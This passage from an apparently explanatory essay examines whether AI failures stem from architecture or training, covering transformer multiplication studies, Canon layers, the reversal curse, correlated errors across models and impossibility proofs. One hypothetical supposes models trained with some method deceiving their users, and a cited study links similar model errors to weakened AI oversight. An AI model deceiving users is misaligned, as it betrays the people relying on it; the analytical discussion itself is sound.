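- With an added objective: The examples contained no worked steps, but the researchers also trained the model to predict a running sum for each digit of the answer. It got 99% right.

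The running sum matters because of how long multiplication works. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at zero. For column k of the answer:

> running sum = (all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of each column's running sum is the answer's digit in that column, and the rest is carried to the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model must write 0 and carry 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends directly on four products and, through the carries, on six more. A model that misses any of these products will often get that digit wrong.

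Bai and colleagues examined how the model trained with worked steps did multiplication. In its first layer, each attention head (one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel) focused on one pair of digits at a time, and the model stored information about their product at an earlier position in the text. In the second layer, the heads collected the products needed for the next digit. A simple formula could recover the running sum from this model's internal signals far more accurately than from those of the ordinarily trained model.

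The ordinary model learned the digits at both ends first, then the third from the right, and never learned the other four. Its errors on those four stopped shrinking even though training was still adjusting the weights to reduce them. The researchers concluded that the model had reached a partial solution that did not use the distant digits it needed, and that small adjustments could not move it away from that solution.

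Making the model bigger did not help. With ordinary training, a 12-layer transformer also got about 1% of the products right, and 80% of the digits. But the two-layer model succeeded with a different training recipe, so it was not too small. Without that result, someone might have concluded from the two ordinary runs that transformers cannot learn this task at any size. The larger model's failure was evidence against a lack of capacity as the explanation, but weak evidence about the architecture. The experiment also tried only one larger size, and Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% after further training on multiplication.

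Both successful methods gave the two-layer transformer information about the intermediate results. They show that the transformer can express the solution and that training can find it with this help. They don't show whether the model could have learned the solution from questions and answers alone.

### Spaces, lines and grids

A much smaller change can also remove most of the failure. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplication problems, with no worked steps and no added objective. The model got 1% of the products right when the digits were written without spaces, and 89%, 80% and 78% across three seeds when they were separated by spaces.

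| Study | Training | Products completely right |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Ordinary, 2 layers | Under 1% |
| Bai and colleagues | Ordinary, 12 layers | About 1% |
| Bai and colleagues | Worked steps, gradually removed, 2 layers | 100% |
| Bai and colleagues | Running sum as an added objective, 2 layers | 99% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | No spaces, 6 layers | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | Spaces between digits, 6 layers | 78% to 89% |

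A transformer predicts each token from its internal state at the token before. Without spaces, that state has to represent one digit while predicting the next. A space gives the model a separate place to work out each digit, and Satariyan and colleagues found information about the carry at the spaces. When they replaced the state at one space with the state from a problem with a different carry, the model's answer usually changed to match. But spaces also lengthen the text, which gives the model more positions for computation, and the experiment did not separate these two effects. The version without spaces had only one run, but its result agreed with the ordinary runs by Bai and colleagues, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large.

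Three different changes each cured most or all of the failure, so transformers don't need any particular one of them. The failing runs all used a recipe that gave the model little help in connecting distant digits. The use of worked steps also has some theoretical support. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a similar staged method works for a simpler task, deciding whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones. The proof assumes a specially restricted attention pattern, so it does not apply directly to multiplication.

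Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that researchers had misdiagnosed the problem, and that multiplication seems to require connections between distant digits only because people write the numbers in a line. Wei instead arranged the products of binary digits in a grid, with the product of digit i of one number and digit j of the other in cell (i, j). Repeating one local rule then finishes the calculation. The rule moves values diagonally towards the first column and passes carries to the next cell.

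A neural cellular automaton, a network that updates every cell using only its immediate neighbours, learned this rule with 321 weights. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six bits, and it was right on every problem tested, up to 4,096 bits. A transformer with 6,625 weights and a version of Mamba, an architecture that reads its input in sequence, learned to predict single steps on the same grid perfectly. But when they repeated the step to finish a multiplication, both failed completely on numbers longer than those in training.

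Wei's experiment shows that a suitable layout and architecture together can make multiplication very easy to learn. It is weaker evidence that the linear layout caused the transformers' failure, because Bai and colleagues kept the numbers in a line and reached 100%, and Satariyan and colleagues reached 89%. The transformer also failed with the grid, at least on longer numbers, which are a harder test than the fixed four digits in the other studies. Wei's networks also had a lot of help, because the grid already contains every product and the training examples included the correct next step. Wei accepts that the layout and the architecture have to be judged together.

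With the automaton too, a single run can mislead, because the result can depend on the random seed. A version with 81 weights learned the full rule in three of ten runs, one with 161 weights in nine, and one with 321 in all ten. A researcher who tried the smallest version only once would probably have wrongly concluded that it was too small to learn the rule.

### When a small experiment hides a difference

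A matched experiment can also wrongly suggest that a choice makes no difference. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared architectures at a size that university researchers can often afford, 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens. Changing only the seed or the order of the data could move benchmark scores by two to four points, which was more than most of the differences between architectures.

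Allen-Zhu therefore also trained much smaller models on artificial tasks, each designed to isolate one skill. In one, a model reads a list of links between items and must follow a chain of several links without writing anything down. These tests suggested that transformers lack an efficient way to pass information between neighbouring tokens. Attention can do it, but the model must learn to find the previous word by searching the whole text.

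His solution is the Canon layer, which adds to each token's internal state a weighted mix of that state and the three before it:

> new hₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t inside the network, and training sets the weights w separately for each number in the list. Canon layers increase the number of weights in a model by less than 0.2%. On the artificial tasks, they let transformers follow chains two to four times as long as they could without them.

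*Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on one to two trillion tokens. Sixteen of these runs tested the effect of Canon layers, using eight matched pairs of transformers with and without them. The two models in each pair had the same data, data order, seed and learning rate. In every pair, the model with Canon layers had the higher average score over 13 benchmarks. If the layers made no difference, the chance of this happening in eight independent pairs would be 1 in 256, but these pairs shared a seed and so were not fully independent. At 8 billion weights, the transformer with Canon layers also needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the other's final MMLU score.

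The earlier experiment was therefore too weak to show a clear difference. At 1.3 billion weights and a trillion tokens, Canon layers raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points, a gain that would be hard to detect when scores swing by two to four points. Allen-Zhu could not say whether the longer training or the better data made the difference visible. The new version in each pair also used a reduced form of position encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position, so the result supports the two changes together rather than Canon layers alone.

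Tuning both versions also mattered. Allen-Zhu cites a study of optimisers in which claimed savings of 29% to 50% shrank to at most 9% once researchers tuned the standard optimiser properly. A new method can look better only because its inventor put more effort into tuning it than into tuning the alternative.

### Retrieval and the two-hop question

The other 48 runs tested linear models. A transformer stores a record of every earlier token and searches these records with attention, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. A linear model compresses the earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, which keeps the computation per token constant. Allen-Zhu trained three kinds, called gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, with the same memory size, data and division of weights between their parts.

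With Canon layers, the best linear models slightly outscored the transformers on the 13-benchmark average. At 8 billion weights, the highest scores were 68.2 and 67.7. But they were much worse at finding a fact in the text in front of them. Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences such as "Ann was born in the year of 1987", mixed them with unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one person's birth year:

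| Unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% to 100% | 99% to 100% |
| 500 tokens | At least 99.5% | 72% to 98% |
| 2,000 tokens, 8 billion weights | Above 97% | 68% at best |

All the models could answer when there was no other text, so the linear ones had not misunderstood the question. Their memory could hold far more than five names and years. The models had also trained on texts longer than 2,000 tokens, and some of the linear ones had trained on much longer texts than the transformers. All three kinds of linear model failed, at every size. This is good evidence that, with this data and amount of training, the linear architectures learned retrieval less reliably than transformers. It doesn't show that they can't learn it, and Allen-Zhu accepts that much longer training or better data might be enough. His general point is that whether an architecture can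 learn a solution in training matters far more than whether the solution exists.

The result also depends on what the model has to retrieve, since a conspicuous sentence is easier to keep in memory than an ordinary one. On a popular test that hides one odd sentence about a "magic number" in ordinary text, every model scored at least 99.4% at 500 tokens.

Nearly all the models failed at a slightly harder question. Allen-Zhu gave the birth years of three people, matched each of them with a new person of the same age, and asked when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. With no unrelated text, every model scored within five points of that, except for the transformers with 8 billion weights, which scored about 50%. They lost most of this advantage when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

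Because every model scored near chance, the scores give almost no evidence about which architecture is better suited to the task. The artificial tasks suggest that the training data were at least partly responsible for the failure. When small models were trained on many examples of following links, a transformer with Canon layers soon became nearly perfect, while the linear models struggled to reach 99% even with one or two links. The transformer can therefore learn the general skill, and the linear models learn it more slowly from the same examples.

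All 64 models learned from the same kind of web text, without added two-step examples, so Allen-Zhu's advice to include reasoning examples early in training remains untested at this scale. Testing it would mean adding such examples to the web text and repeating the large runs. The models also had to answer within ten tokens and had no further training after learning from general text, so their failure is no evidence about commercial models that write out their reasoning.

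### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a failure that seemed to affect language models in general. After training on sentences of the form "A is B", a model often could not complete "B is", a problem they called the reversal curse. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" could learn to name the film when given the director, yet fail to name her when given the film.

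*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test of reversal has to use the correct inverse of the relation. If Ann is Ben's mother, it follows that Ben is Ann's child, but not that Ben is Ann's mother, so a model that does not draw the second conclusion is right.

Language models usually learn by predicting the next token, so a sentence that starts with the director trains them to predict the film from the director, but not the director from the film. If this is the cause, changing the data or the objective should remove the failure. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that showing facts in both orders made accuracy nearly the same in both directions. It concludes that the models understood inverse relations and that word order had caused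 the failure.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested a change in the objective. In masked training, the model has to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They also adapted the idea to ordinary left-to-right models, by putting a copy of the sentence with gaps before the full sentence and training the model to write the full one. During training, the models saw many other facts in both directions, but the test facts in only one. The table gives the share of reversed questions they answered correctly:

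| Test facts | Next-token training | Masked training | Left-to-right, with gapped copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

These comparisons are not perfectly matched. For the nonsense words and celebrities, the masked model was BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the others were versions of Gemma 3 with 4 billion. In the most informative ablation, Coda-Forno and colleagues kept the gaps but never hid the name that a reversed question asks for. Accuracy fell to zero on all three sets of facts, for both kinds of training. The models therefore needed practice at predicting that name.

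The success of the gapped copies also rules out one architectural explanation, that the failure occurs because left-to-right models can't look ahead in the text. The Gemma model still had that restriction when it answered 45% of the reversed celebrity questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* also cites evidence that diffusion language models, which can fill in hidden tokens in any order, are less sensitive to reversal. That comparison alone would not isolate the cause, because a diffusion model differs from an ordinary one in both its objective and the way it reads the text.

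Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a left-to-right model can answer some reversed questions without seeing the facts in reverse, which some researchers had concluded was necessary. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, with no reversed facts and no change to the objective or architecture. A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions about real-world relations, compared with almost none before.

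Ma and colleagues use a simplified one-layer transformer to explain the surprising result that sentences with no information help. The transformer's weights form a table of links from the names in a question to the names it might answer with. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the link from Alice to Bob, but leaves the links from Bob to all the possible wives equally strong. Adding sentences that link each name to itself makes training settle on a different table, in which the link from Bob to Alice is stronger than the links from Bob to the other women. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which is only roughly true of real models. The experiment with the larger model is therefore better evidence that the method works in practice, though that model still answered at most half of the questions correctly.

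These results indicate that much of the failure comes from combining next-token training with facts stated in only one direction. They refute the claim that left-to-right transformers can never answer reversed questions. Models trained with these recipes do answer them, but it is less clear whether the models connect the two directions of a fact, as critics said they didn't. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared their masked models' internal states for a fact and its reverse, and found them about as different as the states for separate facts. The models seem to have stored "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" as two entries instead of deriving one from the other. However, the method could detect only simple, linear connections, so a more complicated link may exist.

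### Interactions, scale and cost

Changing one choice at a time can miss effects that depend on two choices together. Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention at every size when neither had Canon layers, by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average, but the two were within 0.3 points when both had them. A researcher who tested only the models without Canon layers would have credited the lead to Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate memory, when much of its benefit probably came from connecting neighbouring tokens better.

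The effect of Canon layers also varied with the size of the model. Allen-Zhu's figures give these changes in MMLU score, in percentage points:

| Architecture | 1.3 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +2.5 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Gated linear attention | +5.8 | +3.2 | +1.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +3.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| Mamba2 | −2.3 | +2.2 | 0.0 |

A team would have rejected Canon layers if it had tested them only in Mamba2 with 1.3 billion weights, and would have expected far too much of them in larger models if it had tested them only in gated linear attention. Some of these differences may be noise, since MMLU scores moved by two or three points between checkpoints (saved versions of a model) during training. But the fall in Mamba2's score lasted throughout the second half of its training.

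Small experiments can still predict results at larger sizes. Experiments on models with under 100 million weights found that Canon layers help transformers and that linear models are worse at retrieval, and both findings held at 8 billion weights. The small runs cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the large ones. However, the same researcher designed both sets of experiments, and other teams may find cases where results from small models don't hold at larger sizes. The two-layer transformer that learned to multiply is even less like a commercial model, whose training data includes many kinds of arithmetic. It shows that a training recipe can cause this failure, which makes the recipe a plausible but unproven cause of the mistakes in larger models.

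Checking at full scale is expensive. Each of the runs with 8 billion weights cost about $100,000, and the 64 runs together used about 1.2 million hours of processor time, after roughly another million hours for preparation. Allen-Zhu could not afford to repeat the runs with different seeds and varied the learning rate instead. Testing every combination of five suspected choices, each with two options, using five seeds per combination would take 2⁵ × 5 = 160 runs, or $16 million at this price, for models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

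Researchers can do less training by testing only the most likely combinations, or by retraining part of a finished model, as Zhao and colleagues did when they reset its last layers. Partial retraining may miss causes that act early in training. Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model because they don't have its data or its full recipe. At most, they can show that the suspected choice produces the same failure in smaller open models, and that changing it removes the failure at several sizes. The developer could then run the decisive test.

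## If many systems fail alike, is their shared design to blame?

People who can't retrain a model can still compare many finished ones. When ten language models from different companies all fail the same task, it seems unlikely that each company made its own separate mistake, so critics often blame the design that the models share. Their argument runs:

> The systems differ in everything except their design.
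>
> They all fail.
>
> Therefore, their design causes the failure.

Blaming the shared design assumes that the systems have nothing else relevant in common and that they all fail in the same way. Testers can check the second assumption by repeating the tests. The first is almost never true of language models, because their developers train them on much of the same web text and adapt them by similar methods. Anything that the failing systems share besides their design could also have caused the failure.

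### Agreement and difference

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill called this kind of reasoning the method of agreement. If all the cases of an effect have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is probably its cause. Suppose several guests fall ill after a dinner, and the only dish they all ate was the soup. Someone using the method would conclude that the soup made them ill, but would be wrong if the cause was bad water that they all drank and nobody recorded. Mill also recognised that one effect can have several causes. One guest may have eaten bad fish and another bad cream, in which case the soup was harmless.

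Mill's method of difference compares a case where the effect occurs with one where it does not. If the two differ in only one respect, that difference is the cause or an essential part of it. A guest who skipped the soup, ate everything else and stayed well is better evidence about whether the soup caused the illness than one more guest who ate it and fell ill.

Applying this to AI takes systems that lack the suspected design. Suppose nine out of ten transformers fail a task. What this says about the transformer depends on how other systems do:

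| Ten similar systems of another design | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nine fail | A system can easily fail without being a transformer, so the task, the marking or the data may be the cause |
| Two fail | The transformer probably makes failure more likely |
| Nobody has tested any | The results can't separate the transformer from whatever else the ten systems share |

Allen-Zhu's two-step question about birth years belongs in the first row, since transformers and linear models both scored near chance on it. The second row applies only if the two groups are otherwise alike, which is hard to arrange. For example, a conventional planning program did far better than GPT-3.5 on the same planning tasks, but the two differ in almost every way, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

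### How much does a second failure add?

In the earlier worked example, one failure on a test with an even chance of being fair lowered the probability that the class can do the task from 0.7 to 0.51. Now suppose a second system of the same class fails a second test, which also has an even chance of being fair. If the class can do the task, a system never fails a fair test and fails an unfair one 90% of the time.

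If the possible faults in the two tests are independent, the chance that a capable class produces both failures is (0.5 × 0.9)², or 0.2025. If the tests share a single possible fault, they are either both fair or both unfair, and the chance is 0.5 × 0.9², or 0.405. If the class can't do the task, both failures are certain. The new probabilities that the class can do the task are:

> Independent faults: (0.7 × 0.2025) / (0.7 × 0.2025 + 0.3) = 0.32
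>
> Shared fault: (0.7 × 0.405) / (0.7 × 0.405 + 0.3) = 0.49

The gap widens with more failures:

| Failures | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 10 | Under 0.001 | 0.29 |

A test of a class of systems is also unfair if the system tested doesn't represent the class. Two models that learned from the same text therefore share a fault if that text contained no examples of the task, even if different people wrote the two tests.

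The probabilities in the last column fall only because a capable system would sometimes pass an unfair test. If the fault made failure certain, the first failure would lower the probability to 0.54 and further failures would not change it. Ten failures can therefore be nearly conclusive if they have separate causes, or add nothing to the first if they share one.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. They hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on each output. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

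Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

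At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Given the versions' individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. All the common faults the researchers had analysed affected versions from both universities, so the shared mistakes did not come from one university's teaching.

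Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem may be harder, or that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than common ones. They doubted that the specification was at fault, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

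Programs that share no code, author or method can still fail the same tests more often than chance would predict, simply because some tests are harder than others. Suppose 10% of the tests are hard, and each program fails half of the hard tests at random and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails 5% of all tests. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.25% of the tests. Instead, they will both fail 10% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is ten times as many.

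In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the programs were written in different languages and both had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

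Most of the faulty programs mishandled two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The students had also made shared mistakes in geometry, so such mistakes are not unique to language models, though a critic who saw only the AI results might blame the way those models handle geometry.

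Even with all the code available, it can be hard to decide on the common cause. Some of the AI programs measured an angle in a way that would have been equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results after rounding. Ron and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in the specification, while Knight and Leveson had blamed the students' similar mistake with cosines on a poor understanding of numerical analysis.

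### The same wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests show whether two models give the same wrong answer as well as whether they fail on the same question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of hundreds of models. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since good models will naturally agree on many correct answers:

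| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some of the wrong options tempting. Two people who half remember the same course might choose the same wrong option, even if they have nothing else in common.

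In the Hugging Face data, when two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Having the same architecture added 7.6 percentage points, and having the same company added 6.6. Much of the agreement therefore has some other source. But most of the architectures on the leaderboard are versions of the transformer, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of features that all transformers share.

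Some models from different companies may also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. If one derives from the other, or both derive from a third model, a tester who treats their failures as independent is counting nearly the same failure twice.

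More accurate models had more similar errors in these data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used a measure of this form:

> similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of the questions and their errors are independent. They will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so in the simplest version of the measure, the agreement expected by chance is 82%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

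Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same trend. When the key is wrong, models that know the right answer will all give it and be marked wrong. Suppose this affects 3% of the questions. Those questions would account for less than a tenth of the errors made by models that get 40% wrong, but could account for almost a third of the errors made by models that get 10% wrong. They should also be among the hardest questions, since few models would get them "right". Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly greater on the hardest questions, so neither bad keys nor difficulty seems to explain most of the trend.

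*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong according to the answer key. On some of them, every model chose the same answer. These are good questions for an expert to check by hand. If the key is right, the models share a real weakness, and if it is wrong, their agreement is evidence that their answer is correct.

### More or less alike as they improve?

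A study of programming seems to suggest the opposite. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). After removing programs that failed basic tests, they found that 66% of pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance predicts. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Yet the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

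Part of this difference may come from the measure of overlap, which takes the number of tests that two programs both fail, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides the result by the standard deviation. On a set of ten tests, two programs that each fail only the same test get an overlap score of 3. If a strong program fails one test and a weak program fails that test and four others, their score is only 1, although the weak program fails everything that the strong one does. A strong model compared with mostly weaker ones can therefore seem to have unusual failures when it only has fewer of them. The two studies of multiple-choice answers instead measured whether models make the same mistake on a question.

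A high correlation can also come from how researchers define error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The outcome is the same for every model, so it pushes all their errors in the same direction. If two programs each picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 for events with an even chance of happening, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The reported figures are therefore weak evidence that the three models share a fault.

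### Finding the common cause

Several causes could make models fail alike even if their architecture is sound, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible common cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous test items | Have experts answer and re-mark the items that every model fails |
| A hard task | Give it to people or to programs of another kind |
| The same gap in the training data | Train the same architecture on data that fill the gap |
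| Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers | Compare similar models trained with and without those answers |
| Similar training to follow instructions | Compare each model before and after that training |

Goel and colleagues tried to limit the effect of distillation by comparing each model only with models from other developers. This removes many related pairs, but not those where one company trained its model on a competitor's output.

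They also ran a small comparison that bears on architecture and instruction training. Falcon3 comes in a transformer version and a Mamba version, which does not use attention. They compared both with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar size and accuracy. Zero means no more similarity than independent models would have:

| Pair | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
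| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Before instruction training, the Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba were more alike than any two transformers from different developers. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture may matter less than training data and later training. But the table also gives some reason to suspect architecture. In all four comparisons with Llama and Mistral, the Falcon transformer was more than twice as similar to the other model as Falcon Mamba was. After instruction training, transformers from different developers were more alike than the two Falcon models.

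One pair of Falcon models can't show whether shared design makes systems fail alike, especially as the study did not establish that the two had the same training. The evidence about instruction training is more consistent, because similarity rose in all five pairs. This may be because developers use similar instruction data, as Goel and colleagues suggest, but the measure would also rise if the training only raised the probability of answers the models already favoured.

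An older case from image recognition gives clearer evidence that data can be the common cause. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for finding a pattern in a network's mistakes and describing it in words. The paper applied the method to ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network relied, for example, on the colour of a red wolf's coat and on whether a person was holding the fish in a picture of a tench.

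Images that fit the descriptions of ResNet18's hard images were also hard for ResNet50, a larger convolutional network, and for ViT-B, a transformer. Convolution can't be the whole explanation, since ViT-B isn't a convolutional network. All three networks had learned to recognise the same ImageNet categories, so the photographs themselves are a plausible cause.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues tested the effect of data by training a network to judge whether a face was old or young. The training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The network classified 90% of the old men correctly but only 54% of the old women. With the architecture fixed, accuracy on the under-represented groups fell as the imbalance grew. This is close to Mill's method of difference, and it shows that data alone can produce a failure that many networks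 would share if they learned from the same pictures.

### When only some members fail

A failure often appears in only some members of a class. Ron and colleagues tested 48 programs, all generated by language models. In a million tests, 21 of the programs failed at least once and 27 never did. Their shared origin can't by itself explain this difference. The explanation has to include something that varies, such as the model, the harness, the programming language or luck.

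The choice of harness may affect how often programs fail. All 11 programs from the Codex harness that passed the first 200 tests were free of failures, compared with 16 of the other 37. But the researchers ran only OpenAI's models in Codex, so either the models or the harness could explain the difference. They also generated only one program per combination, so they could not measure how much the results vary between attempts.

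A shared design or training method can be partly to blame for a failure even if most of the systems that share it don't fail. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but doctors learned by comparing smokers with non-smokers that smoking greatly raises the risk. Suppose 10% of the models trained with some method deceive their users, compared with 1% of similar models trained without it. The method then makes deception ten times as likely, even though 90% of the models trained with it are honest. If the rate is 10% in both groups, there is no reason to blame the method. We therefore can't judge the method by how many of its models fail unless we also know how often similar models fail without it.

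The students' 27 versions of the interceptor program failed an average of about 700 tests each, and the agents' 48 programs failed an average of 387. This rough comparison gives no reason to think that language models write less reliable programs than those students did on this task. It favors the agents somewhat, because 21 of their 69 attempts were left out of the average after producing no program, crashing or failing one of the first 200 tests.

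### What sample would show that most members fail?

To show that most of the models on sale at a given date fail, a tester has to choose models at random from a full list and account for those built on the same original model. Forty models might be built on only eight originals, and models that share an original tend to pass or fail together.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a simple formula. For n models in families of m, where ρ is the correlation between relatives' results:

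> effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 40 models in families of five and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 40 / 4.2, or about 9.5. Suppose 28 of the 40 models (70%) fail. If the models were unrelated, the usual 95% interval would run from 56% to 84%, and the tester could conclude that most models on the list fail. With an effective sample size of 9.5, the interval runs from about 41% to 99%, so the true share could be under half.

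Leaderboards contain whatever models people chose to submit or the organisers chose to test, often including several versions of the same original model, so they are not a random sample even of existing models. The 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are useful for studying how errors coincide, but the percentage of them that fail a task is weak evidence about models in general.

Existing models are a biased sample of the models that could be built with an architecture, because developers copy recipes that worked for others, drop unpromising ones early and avoid those they can't afford. This makes released models better than most of the possible ones, so a failure they all share is some evidence against the architecture. But it also makes them similar to each other, and a recipe that nobody has tried might avoid the failure. If every current model fails a task, we can more safely predict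 failure for the next model trained in the same way than for one trained on very different data.

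## Can mathematics show that every system of a design must fail?

Surveys of finished models can't settle what an untried model could do, but a proof sometimes can. Take the simplest artificial neuron, which multiplies two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold t. Suppose someone wants it to detect whether its inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. The weights would have to meet four conditions:

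- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The middle two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2t. Since t is at least 0, the sum is also more than t, which contradicts the last condition. So no weights work, and we can know this without training a neuron.

However, the proof covers only a single neuron, and three such neurons in two layers can do the task. Anyone who wants to use an impossibility proof against a design should therefore check five things:

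- Class: Which systems does the proof cover, and is the system in question one of them?
- Task: What exactly can't they do, and does anyone need them to do it?
- Success: Does one mistake count as failure, or must the system be wrong often?
- Resources: What does the proof assume about the length of the input, the size of the network, the precision of its arithmetic and the number of steps?
- Assumptions: Does the proof depend on anything that nobody has proved?

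### Perceptrons

The best-known misreading of such a proof concerns *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Perceptrons were early neural networks for recognising patterns. In the version Minsky and Papert studied, simple detectors each take input from some of the points in an image, and one neuron adds up their weighted outputs and compares the sum with a threshold.

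Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether the number of black points in an image is odd, only if at least one detector depends on all n points in the image. Suppose no detector depends on more than d points and some set of weights works. Rearranging the points doesn't change how many are black, so the average of the neuron's sum over all rearrangements must work too. This average depends only on the number of black points, k, and is a polynomial in k of degree at most d. To get parity right, it has to cross the threshold n times as k goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree d can do so at most d times, so d must be at least n.

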